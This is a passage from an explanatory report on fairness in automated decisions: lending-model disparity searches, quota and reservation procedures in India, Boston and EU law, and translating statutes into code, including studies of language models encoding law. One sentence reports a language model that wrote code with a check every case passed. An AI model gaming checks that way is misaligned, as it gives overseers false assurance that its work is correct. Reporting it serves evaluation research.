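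Upstart replaced its model before the monitor had finished, so nobody adopted Model 2. The monitor recommended its method for future models. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the company accepted nearly everything else, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the presumption that a model within the range was good enough. Upstart said that its business depended on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. It also argued that the proper measure was the difference between two models tested on the same data. The monitor replied that a measurable difference could still be too small to matter. It warned that if firms insisted on exact equality, they would rarely adopt an alternative, and testing could become "window-dressing".

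The two sides never agreed. Upstart offered to develop a lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. In Protect Borrowers' *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), a company executive said that Upstart's own measures achieved the same fairness objectives, but the monitor had not verified this. The monitor had found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, all below its threshold for concern, but the executive said it had confirmed that the model caused no pricing disparities.

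### How equal is "equally effective"?

The dispute over Upstart reflects a disagreement in the law. Until July 2026, the test in the official commentary on Regulation B was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. Under HUD's 2013 housing rule, the test is whether another practice could serve the defendant's interests. HUD deliberately left out the *Wards Cove* phrase "equally effective", but some courts have used it in housing and employment cases. One trial court read it to mean comparable, not identical. In its 2026 opinion on employment, the Office of Legal Counsel took a much stricter view.

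Suppose the lender finds an alternative with an impact ratio of 0.84 that is slightly less accurate than its current model. It tests both on five batches of 1,000 applicants:

| Correct decisions | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 82.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Alternative | 81.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 77.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% |

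The alternative's average is 0.8 points worse than the current model's, which is less than the current model's standard error of about 0.9 points. By the monitor's method, the alternative therefore reasonably achieves the lender's need, and the claimant wins. But the alternative did worse in every batch, so a court that required it to be strictly as effective would let the lender keep its current model.

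Upstart had the better statistical argument. The batches vary because some contain applicants whose outcomes are harder to predict, which affects both models alike and does not make the alternative as good as the current model. The monitor's range also narrows as the number of test batches grows, so a lender that tested on fewer batches would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy. Upstart normally used at least 15 batches, which would have narrowed the range from 10 points to about 5, barely enough to include Model 2. The company also typically replaced a model for an improvement of as little as one point, so it could reasonably object to losing 4.8 points.

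The monitor was right, though, that a real difference can be too small to justify a disparity. Whether it is too small depends on what errors cost the lender as well as on accuracy. For example, an alternative might approve the same number of people but make four more bad loans per 1,000 applicants. The lender's profit would fall by 21% if a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, but by only 4% if it costs twice what a good one earns. A court could therefore find that the alternative reasonably meets the lender's need in the second case but not in the first, whereas a strict requirement of equal accuracy would rule it out in both.

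A firm's own conduct is a better guide to how much performance loss is acceptable than the monitor's range. Relman Colfax describes lenders that tolerate a fall of up to 5% in a performance measure before they rebuild a model. Such a lender would struggle to explain why it could not accept the same fall to reduce a racial disparity.

### The remaining incentive to search

The 2026 federal changes have weakened the incentive most in ordinary consumer credit, which is Upstart's business. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before its new rule took effect. Some legal risk remains, because courts may reject the rule and state law still applies. Leung (2026), writing for a compliance vendor, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that recognise disparate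 impact in lending.

Mortgage lenders, landlords and employers have more reason to search, because they still face private disparate-impact claims under federal law. In *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory advises employers to keep documenting why their screening practices are necessary. A record of a careful search for alternatives would help employers show that necessity.

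Employers also have reasons not to search for an alternative. An employer that has never searched has no rejected models in its files for a claimant to find. Under Title VII, the claimant must also show that the employer refuses to adopt the alternative, which is harder if nobody has identified one. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, choosing a model because of its racial effect could itself be discrimination.

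Firms will keep retraining models to improve accuracy whatever the law requires, and recording each model's disparity adds little to the cost. Searches depend most on legal pressure when they find a smaller disparity at a measurable cost to the business, as the one at Upstart did.

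## Reserving places and giving priority by algorithm

A lender that searches for a less discriminatory model cannot know in advance how many more loans will go to group B. Some universities, school systems and public employers want more control over the result, so they write rules that give places directly to members of a stated group. US law now prevents most such rules based on race. The software only sorts applicants and applies the rule, but small details of the procedure can change who gets in.

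A quota is a number or share of places that must go to a group. Institutions often meet it by reserving places for the group's members. They can also add priority points to members' scores, or favour members only in a tie-break between applicants with equal scores. Other tie-breaks use a lottery or the applicants' ages.

The order in which a college fills reserved and open scholarships can change who wins them, even if the number reserved stays the same. Suppose a college has four scholarships and reserves two for group B. The B applicants score 90, 75 and 70, and the A applicants score 85 and 80. If the college fills the reserved scholarships first, they go to the B applicants with 90 and 75, and the open ones go to both A applicants. The same four people would have won without any reservation. If the college fills the open scholarships first, they go to the applicants with 90 and 85, and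 the reserved ones go to the B applicants with 75 and 70. The A applicant with 80 now loses to the B applicant with 70.

The effect of priority points is harder to predict, because the college cannot tell how many scholarships a given bonus will move to B until it sees the scores. Adding six points to every score in B would not change the winners, but adding eleven would have the same result as filling the open scholarships first.

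### Two kinds of reservation in India

India has reserved government jobs and university places since the 1950s. Vertical reservations cover Scheduled Castes (groups once treated as untouchable), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and, since 2019, economically weaker sections of the population. Horizontal reservations cover people with disabilities and, in several states, women, and usually apply separately within each vertical category and within the open places.

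Sönmez and Yenmez (2022), in *Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations*, explain that vertical and horizontal reservations differ in how they treat a group member who scores well enough for an open place. Under a vertical reservation, she takes the open place and leaves the reserved one for another member of her group. Under a horizontal reservation, she counts towards her group's minimum, which may then be met without selecting anyone else from the group. A vertical reservation therefore works like filling the open scholarships first, and a horizontal one like filling the reserved scholarships first. Vertical reservations are designed this way to give historically oppressed groups more help.

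Recruiters have sometimes confused horizontal and vertical reservations. The Supreme Court of India's *Saurav Yadav & Ors. versus State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors* (2020) describes an earlier case from Rajasthan, where a commission had to give at least 11 of 59 open posts to women. The top 59 candidates already included 11 women, so the commission did not need to change the list. But it took the top 48 candidates, who included the same 11 women, and added 11 more women. The Court ruled in 2007 that the commission had wrongly treated a horizontal reservation as a vertical one.

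### The 1995 procedure and its flaw

The Supreme Court had defined both kinds of reservation in *Indra Sawhney* (1992), but did not explain in detail how to combine them. It did so in *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995):

1. Fill the open places by score, whatever the applicants' caste.
2. Fill each vertical category's reserved places by score from its remaining members.
3. Check whether each list includes enough women, or enough members of any other group with a horizontal reservation. If the open list has too few women, for example, remove the lowest-scoring men and add women.

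Many officials and judges took the third step to mean that only women from the general category, who belong to no vertical category, could make up a shortfall on the open list. Suppose there are two open places, one of them for a woman, and one place for Scheduled Castes:

| Applicant | Score | 1995 procedure | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General man | 95 | Open place | Open place |
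| General man | 90 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Scheduled Caste man | 75 | Scheduled Caste place | Scheduled Caste place |
| Scheduled Caste woman | 70 | Rejected | Open place for a woman |
| General woman | 60 | Open place for a woman | Rejected |

Both procedures start by putting the two general men on the open list. The 1995 procedure then gives the reserved place to the Scheduled Caste man before it checks the open list for women. The list must include one, so the procedure replaces the man who scored 90 with the only general woman, who scored 60. The corrected procedure finishes the open list first. It also replaces the man who scored 90, but it considers every woman and chooses the one who scored 70. It then gives the reserved place to the Scheduled Caste man.

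The old procedure thus rejected a woman from a disadvantaged caste in favour of a lower-scoring woman from outside it. The higher-scoring woman would have got the open place if she had not declared her caste, but applicants could not always hide it. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021), an earlier version of Sönmez and Yenmez's article, reports that officials could infer an applicant's caste from her surname or diploma, and that in parts of India they used this information to deny women open places.

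The problem led to much litigation. Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,128 cases on horizontal reservations in the Supreme Court and state High Courts by October 2021, though some probably concerned other issues. Some states had tried a better procedure and lost in court. Sönmez and Yenmez's *Supplement to "Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations"* (2022) describes a 2013 ruling on 120 petitions, in which the Rajasthan High Court ordered the state to stop letting women from reserved categories compete for the open women's posts.

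### The correction in *Saurav Yadav*

The case that settled the matter began with a 2013 recruitment drive for 41,610 police posts in Uttar Pradesh. When the state filled some remaining vacancies in 2019, it gave open women's posts to 188 women from the general category, the lowest-scoring of whom had 274.89 marks. Sonam Tomar, who belonged to an Other Backward Class, had 276.59 marks but did not get a post. The case involved 21 women from Other Backward Classes who had scored above the cut-off. By contrast, the state had given open posts to men from reserved categories who scored above the open cut-off.

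The state said it was following the Allahabad High Court. In an earlier case its own lawyer had argued that all women should compete for the open women's posts, and the High Court had rejected the argument.

In December 2020 the Supreme Court ruled for Tomar and the others. It held that the open category is not reserved for people outside the vertical categories, so women of any caste may compete for its women's places. The Court ordered the state to offer jobs to the women from Other Backward Classes who had scored above the cut-off. The women from the general category kept their jobs, because there were enough vacancies for both groups.

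The Court said that officials had misread its 1995 judgment, whereas Sönmez and Yenmez attribute the flaw to the 1995 procedure itself. The Court's reading is possible, since the judgment did not expressly bar anyone from the open women's places. But the judgment did say to place candidates "against their respective social reservation categories", which officials understandably took as a bar.

The Court endorsed steps that the Gujarat High Court had set out a few months earlier. The recruiter first completes the open list, including its women's places. If the list has too few women, the recruiter considers women of every caste to make up the number. It then fills each category's reserved places from the remaining candidates, including any men who lost an open place.

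Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed the same procedure in 2019. They prove that, if nobody qualifies for more than one horizontal reservation, it is the only procedure that meets four requirements:

- No place stays empty while an eligible applicant is waiting.
- The recruiter meets each horizontal minimum as far as the number of eligible applicants allows.
- A lower-scoring applicant gets a place ahead of an eligible higher-scoring one only if a horizontal minimum requires it.
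- Nobody uses up a vertically reserved place if she qualifies for an open one, including an open place for a woman.

To see what the last requirement does, suppose the Scheduled Caste woman had scored 80. The old procedure would have given her the Scheduled Caste place and rejected the Scheduled Caste man with 75. The corrected procedure would give her the open women's place and him the Scheduled Caste place. The Court only recommended the Gujarat steps, but Sönmez and Yenmez point out that its judgment makes all four requirements binding, so no other procedure is lawful in these cases.

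### Applicants who qualify twice

The theorem does not cover a woman with a disability, who may qualify for two horizontal reservations. Sönmez and Yenmez give an example with two places, one reserved for a woman and one for a person with a disability. The top scorer is a disabled woman, followed by a disabled man and then a woman without a disability. If the program fills the disability place first, the disabled woman takes it and the woman without a disability gets the women's place. If it fills the women's place first, the disabled woman takes that one and the disabled man gets the other. Either order meets both minimums, but the second admits the two highest scorers.

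A fixed order cannot always give the best result, because the better order depends on who applies. Sönmez and Yenmez instead leave open which reservation each person counts towards. The program repeatedly picks the highest-scoring applicant who would increase the number of protected places it can fill, moving people already chosen to different reservations if necessary. It then fills any remaining places by score. Standard matching algorithms can do this quickly.

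This method counts each person towards only one minimum. *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2026) counts a person towards every minimum she qualifies for, and describes Indian practice as still ambiguous on this point. Under that rule, the disabled woman in the example would meet both minimums, and the second place would be open to anyone. Counting each person once can therefore admit more people from protected groups, though sometimes with lower scores. It is also easier to compute and fits the common Indian practice of announcing a separate number of posts for each combination of category and trait. Since the law permits either method, a recruiter should announce its choice before anyone applies.

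### Boston's neighbourhood seats

In Boston, the order in which school seats were filled nearly cancelled the effect of a reservation for neighbourhood children. Until 1999, children who lived in a school's "walk zone" had priority for all of its seats. The city then cut this to half the seats, as a compromise between people who wanted neighbourhood schools and those who wanted more choice. For years afterwards, neighbourhood children got only about half the seats at popular schools, even though they should also have won some of the seats in the other half, which were open to everyone.

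Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, use a school with 100 seats to explain how reserving half the seats for neighbourhood children can fail to get more of them in. Suppose 100 neighbourhood children and 100 others apply, and the best 100 lottery numbers are split equally between the two groups. Boston filled the reserved half first, so the 50 neighbourhood children with the best numbers would take those seats. The remaining neighbourhood children would all have worse numbers than the 50 luckiest children from elsewhere, who would take every open seat. Each group would get 50 seats, the same number as without the reservation.

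If the school had filled the open seats first, each group would have won 25 of them. The neighbourhood seats would then have gone to 50 more neighbourhood children, for a total of 75.

Dur and colleagues reran the city's assignments for 2009 to 2012, using families' real choices and lottery numbers. These are the results for the kindergarten grade known as K1:

| Rule | Children assigned to a school in their walk zone |
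|---|---|
| No neighbourhood priority | 46.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, as Boston ran it | 47.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, open seats filled first | 54.8% |
| Neighbourhood priority for every seat | 57.4% |

Boston's version had about the same effect as reserving 5–10% of the seats and filling the open seats first. The order in which seats are filled can therefore matter nearly as much as the share reserved, and a city that announces only the share leaves out the order.

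Drawing new lottery numbers for the open seats would have fixed only part of the problem. In the 100-seat example, the remaining 50 neighbourhood children would still compete with 100 others and would win about 17 of the 50 open seats on average. In the real data, a second lottery raised the K1 figure only to 48.4% and left slightly more children without a school.

Filling a school's reserved seats later never reduces the number of eligible children it admits, but it can reduce the number across a whole city. A child who loses a seat at one school may displace someone at the next, and Dur and colleagues construct a three-school example in which reserving an extra seat leaves fewer children with a place in their own neighbourhood. They found no sign of this in Boston. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), which studies school places in Chile, notes that when reservations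 overlap, the order of filling reserved seats also changes who competes for the open ones. A group could therefore have better access to reserved seats without gaining more places overall.

After the explanation, supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset that Boston's reservation had done so little, while supporters of choice wanted to keep the existing order or end the reservation. In 2013 the superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed ending it, partly because a new system would already limit families to schools fairly close to home. The city ended it for the 2013–14 school year.

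### When EU law allows priority for women

India's procedure and Boston's can both run without anyone considering an applicant's wider circumstances. In the EU, an employment rule that favours one sex usually has to take those circumstances into account. The European Court of Justice's *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995) concerned a Bremen law that gave women priority over equally qualified men wherever women made up less than half the staff in a pay grade. Under this law, Kalanke lost a promotion in the city's parks department to an equally qualified woman. The Court held that this automatic priority went beyond promoting equal opportunity and discriminated against men, even though it applied only to ties.

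Two years later, the Court approved a similar rule in *Marschall* (Case C-409/95, 1997). Hellmut Marschall, a German teacher, had also lost a promotion to an equally qualified woman, but his state's law allowed for reasons specific to an individual man that would justify choosing him instead. The Court recognised that employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women because of stereotypes, so equal qualifications do not guarantee equal chances. It accepted the priority on condition that employers assess every candidate objectively, consider each person's circumstances, and set the priority aside when those circumstances justify it. The reasons for setting it aside must not discriminate against women.

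*Badeck and Others* (2000) applied the same test to a law in the German state of Hesse. The Court accepted priority for women as long as it was neither automatic nor unconditional. It was more willing to accept fixed numbers at earlier stages, allowing Hesse to reserve half of certain training places for women and to guarantee qualified women a share of interviews. Software could apply a rule like Hesse's interview guarantee, because the guarantee gives women a chance to compete without deciding who gets the job.

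A program that gives every tied promotion to the woman applies essentially the same rule as Bremen. Its designer could add exceptions, such as priority for a disabled man or one who has been unemployed for a long time, and Hesse's rules included several such exceptions. But a fixed list cannot guarantee that the employer will consider a circumstance nobody anticipated. A safer program would identify the tie and pass both files to an official with enough information, time and authority to choose the man. Recording how often officials choose the man would help show whether they are really reviewing the files.

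The designer also has to decide what counts as a tie. If a program scores people to two decimal places, the priority will hardly ever apply because ties will be rare. Grouping scores into ten-point bands makes the priority apply often, but to people who may not be equally qualified. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a Swedish rule that favoured women who were sufficiently qualified but less qualified than their male rivals. An employer that uses bands therefore needs evidence that the differences within a band do not matter for the job.

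British law is stricter about automated tie-breaks. The Equality Act lets an employer choosing between equally qualified candidates prefer one from a disadvantaged or under-represented group, but not if the employer has a policy of doing so. A tie-break written into software looks very much like such a policy.

### Arguments for and against

Reserved places can help people whose scores understate their ability because they had worse schools or less money for coaching. Employers can reserve places without estimating how much each applicant's score suffered, which would often be impossible. In *Does Affirmative Action Work?* (2016), Bagde, Epple and Taylor found that reservations for disadvantaged castes and women at more than 200 Indian engineering colleges increased attendance, especially at better colleges. The usual objection to reservations is that the people admitted will struggle, but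 the study found no evidence that the policy harmed the students it was meant to help. The study is good evidence about those colleges, but it does not show how reservations affect the quality of public services.

Explicit rules are also easier to check than learned models. Sonam Tomar could support her claim by comparing her marks with the cut-off, while the claimants in *Mobley v. Workday* have spent years arguing over data. But this advantage depends on the institution publishing the order in which it fills places, as well as the number it reserves.

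The main argument against reservations is that particular people lose out. In the Indian example, the man in the general category who scored 90 loses to people who scored 75 and 70, though he may have done nothing to cause their disadvantage and may have had a hard life himself. A reservation is also based on the assumption that everyone in the group needs help, whereas the correction to US transplant waiting lists required evidence for each candidate.

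Supporters reply that treating people identically is only one idea of equality. Peters, in *Positive Action in Favour of Women*, criticises *Kalanke* for overlooking the tension between equal treatment and other aims in European law, such as equal representation of men and women. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but recognising both aims does not settle how much a candidate should lose for the sake of equal representation. A losing candidate gives up less under a tie-break than under a reserved place, because he was no better qualified than the winner. But a tie-break also helps a group less if its members rarely reach the top scores.

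Another objection is that the best-off members of a group take most of the benefit. An Indian judge warned in the 1970s that a "top creamy layer" would leave nothing for the weakest. Filling the open places first helps, because members who would have got in anyway do not use up reserved places. But the reserved places still go to the highest scorers among the remaining members, and these may well come from the group's richer families. India excludes better-off families from the reservation for Other Backward Classes. This solves part of the problem, but applicants must prove their family's position and officials must check it.

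## Writing law and policy as software

A quota is one of the easier legal rules to program, yet Indian officials and judges disagreed for 25 years about a quota procedure that the Supreme Court had set out step by step. Most rules about fair treatment are less precise, so whoever turns one into software has to decide things that the text leaves open. The program may apply a different rule from the one in the law, correctly apply a rule that itself discriminates, or use a fixed number where the law requires judgement.

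### From text to running code

A council might offer hardship grants to low-income residents who have lived in its area for a year. A programmer would have to write software that decides who gets one.

The programmer starts by interpreting the rule. One applicant has lived in the area for ten years but spent last spring in a women's refuge in another town. The rule does not specify whether the year of residence has to be unbroken, so it is unclear whether she qualifies. If the programmer assumes it does, the council will refuse some people who have fled domestic violence, most of them women, although no councillor voted for that.

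Even a numerical rule needs interpreting. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the recorded speeds of a real car. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

A programmer who writes a council's policy as software must define terms such as "low income". It could mean income before or after tax, for one person or a household, over a month or a year. The programmer also has to find the exceptions, which may be in another statute or a court ruling that the policy does not mention. A caseworker might have asked why an applicant's earnings had just fallen and taken the answer into account. The program treats people with the same figures alike, but it does not account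 for anything the figures leave out.

When information is missing, the program could refuse the application, pay the grant, assume a figure or pass the file to a person, and each of these choices is a policy. Australia's robodebt scheme shows how much harm the wrong default can do. Welfare payments depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records gave only yearly totals. If someone did not supply payslips, the system spread the total evenly over the year. A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout and to owe money back. The government wrongly raised hundreds of thousands of debts and settled a class action at a cost of more than A$1.8 billion.

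Testing catches some errors, but a programmer who misreads the law will repeat the mistake in the tests if she writes both the program and the expected answers. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) found that participants did not recognise the errors in legal software they had built themselves.

Somebody also has to update the program when the law changes, and transitional rules are easy to overlook. In 2015 South Korea changed its test for whether a company counts as a small or medium enterprise. A clause at the end of the amending decree let companies that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) compared a hand-written program's results with the status that listed companies reported. For 2015 to 2017, the program agreed with 83–86% of the reports when it left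 out that clause and 89–90% when it included it.

At each of these steps, the programmer or her employer, often a contractor, can make policy decisions that belong to the council or the legislature. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argues that programmers inevitably alter rules when they put them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts cannot review the changes. The programmer in the example could avoid much of this by sending her questions to the council and keeping the answers with the code.

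### Colorado's incorrect rules

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in 2004 to decide who qualified for food aid, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. The mistake affected almost exclusively women, although no legislature or agency had chosen that result.

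*The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in American benefits systems to mistakes or inattention more often than to intent. Appeals did not reliably correct these errors because, as Citron explains, people did not get meaningful notice of the reasons for a decision, and hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was right.

In 2008 Colorado repaid $9.4 million to the US Department of Agriculture because of errors in processing food aid, according to a case study by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Incorrect rules may not account for the full amount, since the same study describes county workers who copied data by hand from one screen to another and might go through 80 screens for a moderately complex application.

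Colorado still uses the system. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an anti-poverty organisation, described errors in which the system filled in outdated financial information or the wrong deadline for a reply. In *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025), the organisation reports that the state has paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30–50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update the programming. A state that depends on one contractor for so long may struggle to check how the contractor has interpreted the rules.

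### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in childcare benefits. In July 2020 the country's data protection authority reported that inspectors had considered claimants' dual nationality when they assessed claims and looked for organised fraud (Associated Press, 2020). The office had also used it in a system that automatically classified claims by risk.

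The authority found that the tax office did not need to know a Dutch citizen's second nationality for any of these purposes. The office should have deleted the data in January 2014 but still held it on more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner". It imposed a fine of €2.75 million in December 2021, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, and later a separate fine of €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022)).

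The problem in these findings came from the tax office's decision that nationality was relevant, not from a programming error. The office's software applied that decision on a large scale. A programmer who compared the code with the office's instructions could have found that they matched. To find the problem, someone had to compare the instructions with the law and ask why the office needed each piece of data.

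Removing nationality from the software would not have been enough, because inspectors also used nationality. Parents who went to court got little help because the highest administrative court upheld the tax office's position (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal*, 2021).

The legal claim can also depend on the source of a discriminatory result. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026), Edwin Eboigbe links rules deliberately written into code to disparate treatment law, and patterns learned from skewed data to disparate impact law. For untested design choices, he points to a duty to investigate that courts have not yet fully developed. The council's choice of an unbroken year could be one such choice.

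### When a threshold replaces judgement

Lawyers call words such as "reasonable", "necessary" and "proportionate" open-textured, because nobody can list in advance every situation to which they apply. Legislatures often use such words so that officials and judges can deal with unforeseen cases. A program needs a condition it can evaluate, so its designer may substitute a number, as toolmakers did when they treated the four-fifths rule as the definition of disparate impact.

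A German hospital rule shows that applying a numerical threshold alone can give the wrong legal result. Hospitals may perform certain operations only if they expect to do a minimum number a year, but health insurers can reject a hospital's forecast only if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over the four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%. Software that applied only the minimum would have wrongly excluded about a third of these sites at first and nearly two-thirds later.

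Thresholds are predictable and cost little to administer, whereas an official with wide discretion may be biased. One sensible compromise is to let software settle only the clear cases. The council's program could accept anyone with an unbroken year of residence and send everyone else to a caseworker, so that it never refuses someone because of an assumption about what "a year" means.

### One clause divided into its parts

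Section 20 of Britain's Equality Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments when a practice puts a disabled person, including a job applicant, at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), an applicant with Asperger's syndrome asked to write short answers instead of taking an online multiple-choice test. The employer refused, and an appeal tribunal upheld a ruling in her favour.

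The table shows how far software could apply the duty to a case like hers.

| Part of the duty | What code can settle | What needs data | What needs a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer applied a practice to her | Whether it set her the test | Application records | Usually nothing |
| She is disabled | Whether she has a condition that the Act covers automatically, such as cancer; whether an impairment has lasted 12 months | Medical evidence | How far an impairment affects her daily life |
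| The practice put her at a substantial disadvantage | Whether she failed the test | Results for people with and without her condition | Whether the format caused her difficulty |
| The employer knew, or should have known | Whether she disclosed her condition on the form | Her messages to staff | What the employer should have realised |
| The employer took reasonable steps | Whether it offered an adjustment from a fixed list | The cost and likely benefit of each option | Which steps were reasonable for her and this employer |

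An employer might program the last part as "give 25% more time to anyone who asks". That is a good minimum and would help many applicants, but it would not have solved Brookes's problem, which was the format of the test. The form therefore also needs a way to request other adjustments, and those requests have to reach someone who can change the test.

The data are also limited, because the duty concerns the individual's difficulty, which average results may not show. The European proportionality test would leave even more of the decision to a judge.

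### How far people agree

People who separately translate the same legal text into code can produce quite different rules, which suggests that the text has no single natural translation. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested this with two groups of four law students in Bangladesh, who encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in a formal logic. When the groups worked on their own, only 18% of their rules matched, or 37.5% counting differently written rules with the same meaning. On other sections, which they had encoded earlier while the researchers monitored them, 87% matched, or 97% by the broader count.

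In an earlier experiment, three legally trained coders encoded the same act. None of their rules matched when they worked alone, and only 1% matched after they agreed on key terms. After the researchers standardised naming and structure, these figures rose to 17% and 39%.

Some of these differences are harmless. One person may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, with identical results. Both experiments were also small, and the coders encoded different sections with help than they did alone. The high agreement in Bangladesh came partly from the researchers' guidance. Shared conventions make coders more consistent, but coders who agree can all make the same mistake, so agreement does not show that the rules are correct.

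### Language models that translate statutes

Language models can write such code quickly, but published accuracy figures measure different things. The simplest measure is whether the code is valid. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python, and nearly all the code compiled. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language for legal rules, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid.

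Valid code can still be wrong. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of a model from January 2024 in which the model generated code with a check that every case passed. The model also left out time limits unless someone asked for them. When it invented a function, the mistake was easier to catch because the program would not run.

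A better test compares the decisions that the encoded rules produce with the official ones. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, did this for Dutch planning rules encoded by GPT-5.1, using the government's own software for checking whether a permit is needed. The model was given the questions in that software and the types of answers it produced. On average, the model's versions matched the official result in 51–53% of scenarios. When only the best of five attempts was counted, a third of the versions matched in every scenario and half matched in at least 90%.

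The average may understate how well the model would do in practice, because rare combinations of answers counted as much as common ones. But one version of a rule on wind-turbine noise gave the same answer as the official model only 30% of the time, even though the two were closely similar in structure, so a lawyer who only looked over the diagram could have approved it.

Newer models can do much better on some rules. When Bae gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the relevant Korean provisions, the programs it wrote matched Bae's own interpretation in 98.9% of cases. They matched companies' self-reported status in 89.0% of cases, almost the same rate as Bae's hand-written program. The remaining 11% isn't a measure of the model's errors, because Bae's program omitted a test of whether a company was independent of a larger group, and some companies may have reported the wrong status. Still, scoring the programs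 only against Bae's interpretation would have made them look more reliable than the evidence supports.

Comparing how several models encode a law can reveal where its text is unclear. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models encode ten EU provisions and used a logic solver to find cases on which the encodings differed. About half of the pairs of encodings similar enough to compare differed on at least one case. For example, the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's race from biometric data has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. Four models exempted any law-enforcement use, while four exempted it only if the data had been lawfully acquired.

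The European Commission and civil-society groups have disagreed about the same exception, so better programming cannot settle the disagreement. In another case, a model wrongly treated two alternative conditions in a consumer law as if both were necessary. A lawyer has to distinguish disagreements about the law from model errors. The method also misses any error that all the models share, and the models were given only the article itself, without the guidance a lawyer would consult.

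In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a US state agency that said its AI had "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. Even if such a system is usually right, the agency needs to know which interpretation of the rules the system applies and who approved that interpretation.

### Remedies

Drafting the law and the code together can prevent mistranslation. If a programmer asks about the woman in the refuge before the council votes, councillors can add an exception. But drafters may prefer rules that are easy to program and drop discretion that people need. The legislature also has to say which version prevails if the text and the code differ. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, stresses the related question of how writing legal norms in code changes their legal effect.

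Formal languages can make existing law easier to check. *Catala* (2021) describes a language that keeps each piece of code next to the legal text it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can review them together. They can write a general rule followed by its exceptions, as statutes often do. If two exceptions give different answers, the program reports a conflict, and if no rule applies, it reports an empty result. *Closing the Loop* treats a conflict as a sign of ambiguity in the law and an empty result as a sign of a gap. A caseworker can then look at the problem, whereas an ordinary program might have continued with a hidden default.

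Publishing the code lets outsiders find mistakes. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) notes that France applied a tax code of about 3,500 pages using a programming language designed in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how researchers turned that secret software into a public, reusable version. According to Bae, the public version passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Bae also reports that a Catala version of French family benefits revealed a rule missing from another public program.

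A formal language would have encoded the Dutch use of nationality as faithfully as any other rule. Publishing the list of inputs would have been more useful, because a parent or journalist could have seen that it included nationality. An agency can publish that list and still withhold details that would help people commit fraud, such as exact cut-offs.

Lawyers should write test cases from the law without looking at the code. For the hardship grant, the cases could include the woman from the refuge, someone with no payslips, and two applicants who differ only in nationality. The council would rerun the tests after every change in the law or the software. Past decisions can supply more cases, but only after a lawyer has checked them, because a program that reproduced the Dutch tax office's old decisions would also reproduce the discrimination in them.

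When the software lacks data, finds conflicting rules or reaches a word that calls for judgement, it should pass the case to a person with the time and authority to decide it. The council should also record who has to wait. If most people with interrupted residence are women leaving refuges, sending their files to a slow queue could put them at a new disadvantage, even if caseworkers eventually approve every case.

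## Checking the system in use

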